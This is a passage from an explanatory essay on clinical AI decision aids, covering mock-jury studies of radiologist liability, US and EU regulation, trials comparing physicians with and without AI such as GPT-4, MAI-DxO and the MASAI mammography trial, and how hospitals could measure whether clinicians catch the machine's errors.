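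The American result in 2023 showed the same pattern but was much weaker. The AI's agreement made a difference of 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. Tacconelli and colleagues treat this as a successful replication, and the direction did hold up. But the AI's effect was only about a third as large as in 2020, so the 2020 figures probably aren't a good guide to its size. In the German groups, the AI's agreement helped the doctor in every comparison, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

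Both teams conclude that malpractice law may hinder medical AI less than Price and colleagues feared. The results seem less reassuring about over-reliance. The patient always came to harm, so the doctors who accepted the AI's advice had accepted bad advice. The American participants still rated them as more reasonable than the doctors who had rejected good advice.

The experiments leave out much of a real trial, including testimony from experts for each side and discussion among jurors. Tobia and colleagues also excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks. More people remained in the groups where the doctor accepted the advice (761) than in those where the doctor rejected it (595), so the makeup of the groups may have differed slightly. The results were similar when the researchers included everyone.

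### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

For a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues had more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to five versions of the story. The table combines figures for the brain bleed from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

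| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It also found no bleed | 50% |
| It also found no bleed, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the fifth version, participants learned that the AI had flagged the bleed and what its error rate was. Fewer sided with the patient than when participants knew only about the flag. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had also missed it.

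The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story, and the patient suffered the same harm. Compared with a version that didn't mention AI, the share of participants who held the radiologist responsible was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI had correctly flagged the problem, but only about 6 points lower when the AI had made the same mistake.

Some of that penalty is reasonable. A layperson can't tell whether a bleed was easy to see, and the software's finding it is some evidence that it was visible. The radiologist had also received a warning, which is a reason to look harder. But a flag is weaker evidence if the software often flags healthy patients, and participants who knew only that it had been right this time couldn't tell whether it did. Bernstein suspects that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right.

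A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear either error rate, since both could help the radiologist. If most of the AI's flags are false alarms, the radiologist had good grounds to doubt this one. If the AI's negative results are almost never wrong and it missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Hospitals would need to know these rates for their own patients, though, because they vary with how common the condition is.

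### Reading the scan twice

In a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Bernstein's group again used a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but varied when the radiologist read the scan. In one version, the radiologist read it once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. In both versions, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed.

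Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports results from the 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. That 53% is close to the figure for a radiologist who worked without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the added blame for disagreeing with the AI.

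Jurors are entitled to treat a second reading as evidence of care, but the one they credited found nothing, and it isn't clear that reading twice would help real patients. In the few experiments that asked doctors to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, their accuracy didn't improve. A hospital that adopted the procedure could therefore reduce its legal risk but miss as many bleeds as before, while paying for the radiologists' extra time. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading protects the radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

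### Following an alarm you don't believe

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, says of the radiologist's position, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who orders another scan avoids that risk. The patient gets the extra radiation and worry, and somebody else pays the bill. Ordering tests mainly to avoid lawsuits is called defensive medicine, and it existed long before AI.

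The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how much the legal risk created by an AI's flag could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose a radiologist normally orders a follow-up scan when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. To make the effect of the law as large as possible, suppose too that the radiologist's only concern about a miss is losing a lawsuit. If the flag raises the chance of losing from 56% to 73%, a miss becomes 1.3 times as bad for the radiologist, and the threshold falls to about 1.5%. That would change the decision for very few patients.

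However, a flag on record may also make the patient more likely to sue. If it doubled the chance of a lawsuit, the threshold would fall to about 0.8%. Doctors may also react to how likely a lawsuit feels, which could be well above the actual chance.

A radiologist who never dared to overrule the AI would do a lot of harm in screening. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, an AI correctly flagged 4 cancers but also flagged about 50 healthy women. A large part of the radiologist's job is to spare those 50 a recall.

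The mock verdicts would also discourage radiologists from reading scans carefully when patients most need it. Participants were most lenient when the radiologist and the AI had missed the same bleed. But when the AI misses something, the radiologist is the only remaining safeguard, and people reading scans already tend to overlook what software leaves unmarked. If real verdicts follow the same pattern, radiologists lower their legal risk by agreeing with the AI, whether or not it flags something.

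Doctors who can choose when to consult an AI may respond differently. Tinglong Dai, an expert on business analytics, modelled this choice with colleagues at Johns Hopkins. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), the model predicted that doctors would use AI least when they are unsure what to do, which is when one would expect them to use it most. This makes sense if a doctor fears a recorded disagreement, since disagreement is least likely in easy cases. The prediction doesn't show what doctors actually do.

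The mock-jury experiments show that radiologists have a legal reason to accept more of an AI's false alarms, but no study has yet measured whether fear of a lawsuit makes them do so.

### Who should pay?

The traditional position is that the doctor makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The Alabama developer put this position in the licence, and de Dombal took the same view when he compared his program to a stethoscope. Health workers in surveys also say they want to keep the final decision. A good argument for this position is that the doctor can examine the patient, ask more questions and order another test, while the software has only the data it received. Patients also have one identifiable person to hold to account.

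Shefali Patil and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Johns Hopkins disputed this in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025. They argued that people see the doctor as controlling the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They noted that people consistently considered doctors more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that bought it or the regulators. In a university press release quoted in Medical Economics, Patil said that AI forces doctors to "flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain".

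Doctors have some control, since they can usually reject the advice, but someone else chose the software, its cutoff, how it displays its output and how many patients each doctor must see. The chest X-ray experiment suggests a stronger version of Patil's argument, because the radiologists lacked the information they needed to combine the AI's probability correctly with their own.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The framework also targets contracts in which a hospital or doctor agrees to cover a vendor's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants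 hospitals, insurers and vendors to take responsibility if they required doctors to use the product. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA's argument is strongest where the doctor had no real chance to catch the error. In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to verify it. But the AMA has an obvious interest in the outcome. A patient could also lose out if the law protected the doctor before giving the patient an effective claim against anyone else.

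A liability shield could also make over-reliance worse, depending on how the law defines using a product "as intended". If following the AI counts as proper use and overriding it doesn't, only doctors who follow it are protected, which increases the pressure to agree. A law could avoid this by protecting any doctor who checked the advice and recorded their reasons, whatever they decided.

The best argument for holding developers and hospitals responsible is that they can see patterns an individual doctor can't. A developer can compare thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients. A hospital can check how often its alarms are false and change the cutoff. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts are increasingly finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible".

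Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, since outsiders have trouble finding flaws in a "black box". AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes new monitoring duties that ignore how risky a product is.

Suing a developer is hard, however. According to Medical Brief, Glenn Cohen, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis, said that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI works, propose a better design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. The doctor, hospital and developer may all blame each other, and their contracts may already have shifted liability among them.

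### What the rules require

Malpractice law applies after someone comes to harm. Regulators can act earlier, by setting conditions for the software before doctors use it.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many decision aids as medical devices. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
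- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA explained how it interprets these conditions in guidance from 2022, which it revised in January 2026. The 2022 version generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options. Under the revised version, the FDA won't enforce device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA expects developers to explain in plain language which data the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in testing.

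This condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can satisfy it by giving doctors the right information, without showing that they read it or use it to find errors. Jabbour's experiment gives little reason to assume they would, since most of the harm from the biased model remained when clinicians saw explanations.

Software that reads scans can't use the exemption. For some of these products, the FDA asks for a study in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. Of all the requirements described here, this comes closest to testing whether doctors catch the software's mistakes. But the study can show a good overall result even if doctors do worse with the software when it is wrong, because those cases are rare.

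The AMA says a separate federal rule against discrimination, which it opposed, requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms. This gives doctors another duty that is hard to meet without information from the developer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

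These requirements don't yet bind the makers of diagnostic devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

People who are aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and planted errors lowered physicians' scores in Qazi's trial despite their training. The Act requires developers to test that their systems comply with its rules, including the rule on human oversight. But it doesn't require them to measure how many of the machine's errors the overseer catches, or set a minimum. Article 14 requires two people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

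The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A patient who sues the maker must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. This partly solves the problems Cohen describes. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

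The directive also limits the usual defence that a doctor should have caught the mistake. If a defect and a doctor's error both contributed to the harm, the maker still owes the patient full compensation, though it may recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. The maker can still argue that its software wasn't defective, because the instructions told doctors to check every result. A patient could reply that over-reliance was foreseeable, since courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product. It is not yet clear which argument courts will accept.

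None of these rules requires anyone to measure how often clinicians catch the machine's errors in everyday use. Lawsuits don't reveal this either, because each one examines a single patient's case after the harm has happened. Hospitals could collect the figures by recording clinicians' judgements on each alert, as Johns Hopkins did for sepsis. But patients' lawyers may be able to use those records as evidence, which gives hospitals a reason not to keep them.

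## When does a human check improve on the machine alone?

Hospitals usually leave the final decision to a clinician, and the law often expects them to, on the assumption that a person will catch some of the machine's errors. But experts who could overrule a formula tended to make results worse overall. If clinicians do the same with a machine, patients would be better off without the human check.

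A check can help only if the clinician is right in some cases where the machine is wrong, either because they have information the machine lacks or make different mistakes. They must also be able to tell, at least roughly, which cases those are.

Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases and a doctor does so in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
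|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong | 18 | 2 |

The doctor and the machine disagree in 26 cases, and the machine is right in 18 of them and the doctor in 8. A doctor who always defers to the machine gets 90 right, one who tosses a coin over each disagreement gets 85 on average, and one who can always tell who is right gets 98. To beat 90, the doctor has to overrule the machine rightly more often than wrongly. With 8 chances to do so rightly and 18 to do so wrongly, the doctor must be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule the machine when it is wrong as when it is right.

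If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the machine's, this ratio is the machine's odds of being right divided by the doctor's, here 9 divided by 4. The ratio rises as the machine improves. If a new version is right in 97% of cases, the doctor would have to be about eight times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. A check that helped before an upgrade can therefore do harm after it, even if the doctor is as good as before. The ratio is higher if the same cases are hard for both, because the doctor is then right in fewer of the cases that the machine gets wrong.

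### Experiments that measured person, machine and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the combination did better.

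| Combination compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | – |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | – |

AI usually helped people, but people usually didn't improve on an AI that was better than they were. One experiment in the 2024 analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was 73% accurate on both. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

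Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason, which is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations they studied. People who stay close to their own first answer lose little accuracy when they are better than the AI at the task, but a lot when the AI is better.

Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses, and both averages combine doctors with other kinds of participants. The 2026 analysis also relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, extraction errors are unlikely to have reproduced the earlier result by chance.

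Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people did better with AI, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done alone.

### Physicians with a language model

The best-known medical example is a randomised trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases, taken from a set of 105 that researchers wrote up for a 1994 comparison of four expert systems. All the physicians could use their normal resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps they would take. Graders scored the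 answers without knowing who had written them.

| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The 2-point difference between the groups of physicians could easily be due to chance, though a benefit of up to 8 points is still possible. Every physician whose transcript was still available had used GPT-4, so a failure to use it doesn't explain why the difference was so small.

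The physicians in Goh's trial may not have known how to use GPT-4 well. The researchers refined their own prompt before they tested GPT-4 alone, and they gave it the whole case. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, examined this explanation using a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with a clinician. However, a model that works closely with a doctor can repeat the doctor's own diagnoses. Alternatively, the physicians in Goh's trial may have read good advice but kept their own answers.

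GPT-4's lead may also exaggerate how much better it was at diagnosis. The scoring gave points for each finding that supported or opposed a diagnosis. A language model can fill in every part of the answer in seconds, while the physicians spent about nine minutes on each case. The trial also removed the main advantage a doctor would have in practice. Other clinicians had already interviewed the patient, chosen the relevant facts and written them down, so the physicians had no information that GPT-4 lacked.

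A second trial, on managing patients rather than diagnosing them, had more encouraging results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered open-ended questions about five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6 points higher than those without it. This suggests that language models can help physicians, but it doesn't show whether physicians using GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

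### Stronger models against physicians

More recent studies have compared stronger models with physicians working separately. Their results depend heavily on what the physicians could use.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024; final version 2026). One part of the study used real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to Fortune (2026), two internal medicine physicians and the model each gave diagnoses, and two other physicians judged them without knowing which came from the model. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or close in 67% of cases and the physicians in 55%.

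Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that the model had only the records and the limited information available to physicians at the time, which made the comparison fair in that respect. But the physicians were not emergency specialists, and a test based on records doesn't measure a doctor's ability to notice things at the bedside that nobody wrote down.

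Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has to gather the information itself. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each consultation starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or the AI then asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model reveals only the findings they ask for. Inside MAI-DxO, one language model plays the roles of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests.

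The physicians averaged 20% accuracy, and MAI-DxO reached 80% with OpenAI's o3 model, or 85.5% when the researchers spent more on tests. Most of that accuracy came from o3, which scored 78.6% by itself. The panel mainly reduced the estimated cost, from $7,850 a case to about $2,400.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians had restricted access to textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues. The version of the study published in *Science* in October 2026 partly answers this, because it includes physicians who could use textbooks and web searches. Reuters (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, reported that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. In a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, 박 (2026) wrote that MAI-DxO scored 83%, physicians without references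 22%, and physicians with textbooks and web searches 36%. On data from American emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

References therefore closed some of the gap, but most of it remained. 박 also repeats TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, whereas a hospital would normally send such puzzling cases to a specialist or a team.

These comparisons suggest how hard it would be for a physician to review the machine's answer, though none of them tested this. The table applies the ratio from the invented example and again assumes that errors are unrelated.

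| Test | Machine right | Physicians right | How much likelier physicians must be to overrule a wrong answer than a right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, emergency patients | 67% | 55% | 1.7 times |
| MAI-DxO, emergency admissions | 80% | 47% | 4.5 times |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases, physicians with references | 83% | 36% | 8.7 times |
| MAI-DxO, journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 17 times |

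An experienced doctor might well manage 1.7. A generalist is much less likely to be able to check MAI-DxO on the journal cases, unless they know something about the patient that the system had not asked about. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show how often doctors have such information.

### Radiologists who overruled an AI

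In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), radiologists who checked an AI's diagnoses of prostate cancer were less accurate than the AI alone. Eight practising radiologists judged whether magnetic resonance images from 75 patients showed a significant cancer. Biopsies had already established the correct answers. For each patient, each radiologist gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases alone and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%.

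On average, a radiologist and the AI disagreed about 22.6 of the 75 patients. The published percentages imply roughly this breakdown:

| | AI right | Radiologist right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist kept their own diagnosis | 10.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Radiologist switched to the AI's | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Total | 13.6 | 9.0 | 22.6 |

The radiologists could have improved on the AI in the 9.0 cases in the bottom row. Someone who always picked correctly between the radiologist's answer and the AI's would have been right in about 81% of all cases, 12 points better than the AI alone. The radiologists did have some sense of when to defer. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept 89% of their right answers but only 74% of their wrong ones, so they were 1.2 times as likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong as when it was right. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to be 1.5 times as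 likely.

At least a month later, the radiologists returned to read 100 scans, half from the first round. Chen and colleagues first showed each radiologist their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and how often changing their mind had helped. This time, the radiologists saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. They overruled it in about 22 cases and were right in 35.3% of those. They corrected about 8 of its errors but rejected about 14 of its correct answers, so their accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 76.0% for the AI alone. Their reported accuracy when they followed the AI was 87.3%, but the paper's other figures imply about 79%.

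These overrides added both missed cancers and false alarms, so caution about missing cancers can't excuse them. Among the overruled patients who had cancer, the radiologists called it in only 37%, and the AI had correctly called it in the other 63%.

The feedback didn't noticeably help either. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, assisted accuracy was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after. This is weak evidence against feedback in general, because there were only eight radiologists and the order of the AI's advice changed at the same time. But it suggests that telling doctors the machine is more accurate overall doesn't teach them to recognise the cases where they are right and it is wrong.

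The radiologists and the AI saw the same images. In a clinic, a radiologist might also know the patient's blood test results and history, and an override based on those could be right much more often.

### Ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is to show the AI's advice to every reader. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a mammography experiment in which this raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79% but saved no time. The arrangement also exposes readers to wrong advice, which in experiments has led them to miss abnormalities and raise false alarms.

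A screening programme can instead have the AI read separately. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist was suspicious, or the AI's score passed a cutoff, the case went to a meeting that decided whether to recall the woman. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement worked better than the usual two readers. The AI can't influence the radiologists' first opinions, so its errors and theirs stay as independent as possible. People at the meeting still have to resolve disagreements, but they can compare opinions that were formed separately.

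The strongest evidence comes from a third arrangement, in which the AI's score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the software's output.

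The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. A rise would have meant that the single reader was missing cancers. The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with earlier results summarised by Sánchez.

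| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, and the true rate could be up to 18% higher with AI, just inside the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to tolerate.

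Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, interprets as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but some may have been slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

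MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, so it can't show directly whether the radiologists improved on the AI alone. *Performance across different versions* used Norwegian data to examine the scores that the same software gave to cancers found by screening. The version used in MASAI gave 87.1% of them a score of 10. If the AI had cleared every examination with a lower score, radiologists would not have seen about one in eight of these cancers. With a newer version, the figure would have been about one in 15.

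The same version also gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10, though the radiologists had not found these cancers at screening. Radiologists and AI therefore miss different cancers, which is one of the two conditions for a gain. Deciding which of the top-scoring women have cancer is harder, since healthy women get top scores too.

Programmes could go further and let the AI decide some cases alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for damage to the retina, and no specialist reviewed its results. It caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it, enough to meet the targets agreed with American regulators. The trial didn't compare the software alone with software plus a human check, so it doesn't show whether a human check would have improved the results. Agarwal's calculations for chest X-rays also favoured letting the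 AI decide its most confident cases alone, but no hospital has tested that policy on patients.

The second condition, knowing when to overrule the machine, is easier to meet if the reader has only a few doubtful cases to think about. This may be why sorting did well in MASAI. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways too.

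### Does the checker's skill survive?

All of this assumes that doctors' ability stays the same. If they get worse at finding what the machine misses, the check becomes less useful.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. A 2025 study found that in colonoscopies done without the software, this share fell from 28.4% before the software became part of doctors' routine to 22.4% afterwards.

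A drop of 6 points is large enough to matter, but the study has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after comparison. Once the software was available, doctors may also have chosen to skip it for certain colonoscopies, such as simpler cases or those on busier days.

Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to seeing marks may search less carefully when there are none, and recover after a week without the software. Researchers would have to follow the same doctors through repeated periods without it to tell lost skill from a temporary drop in care. The surgeons in the first Leeds trials only slipped back towards their old level, but if the colonoscopy result is right, these doctors fell below theirs.

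Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and still relied on this one study as evidence for the loss of unaided skill. Sánchez concluded that nobody has established how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

Patients probably still benefit overall while the software is running, because the gains in the two trials were 9 and 14 points. The loss would matter when the software fails, when a hospital doesn't have it, and when it doesn't mark an adenoma.

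### What a hospital would have to measure

To find out whether its clinicians improve on the machine, a hospital has to record what the machine would have done alone. It also needs three other figures.

The first is override accuracy, which is how often the clinician is right after overruling the machine. For a yes-or-no question, the clinician has to be right in more than half of the overruled cases to improve on the machine. If there are several possible diagnoses, both can be wrong, so the clinician only has to be right more often than the machine. The hospital should count overruled alarms separately from overruled all-clears, because a missed cancer and a needless biopsy are not equally bad, and it has to follow up both. If a radiologist dismisses a flagged mammogram, the woman will not have a biopsy, so a missed cancer may not come to light for a year or two.

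Override accuracy can be high even when the human check corrects few errors. A doctor who overrules the machine once a year and is right has perfect override accuracy but may have accepted a hundred errors. So the hospital also needs to know what share of the machine's errors its clinicians catch.

Ordinary work includes too few machine errors to measure how often one clinician catches them. If the software misses one cancer per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year will encounter about five of those misses. Catching three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The hospital could mix old cases that the machine got wrong into the normal workload. If the radiologist caught 30 of 50 such cases, the range would narrow to between 45% and 74%. These cases must stay rare, because readers behave differently when they expect many cancers. Some clinicians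 should also read the same cases without the machine, so that errors nobody can see aren't counted as failures of the check.

The last figure is how well clinicians perform without the machine, measured over several years. The hospital can also use old cases for this, with the machine's output hidden, so that no current patient is denied useful advice. A decline would be an early warning that clinicians are losing the ability to work when the machine fails. To find out whether the machine caused the decline, the hospital would need to compare these clinicians with similar ones who seldom use it.

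These figures apply to one version of the software. After an update, the machine makes fewer or different errors, so a clinician's record of overruling the old version no longer shows whether they should overrule the new one.
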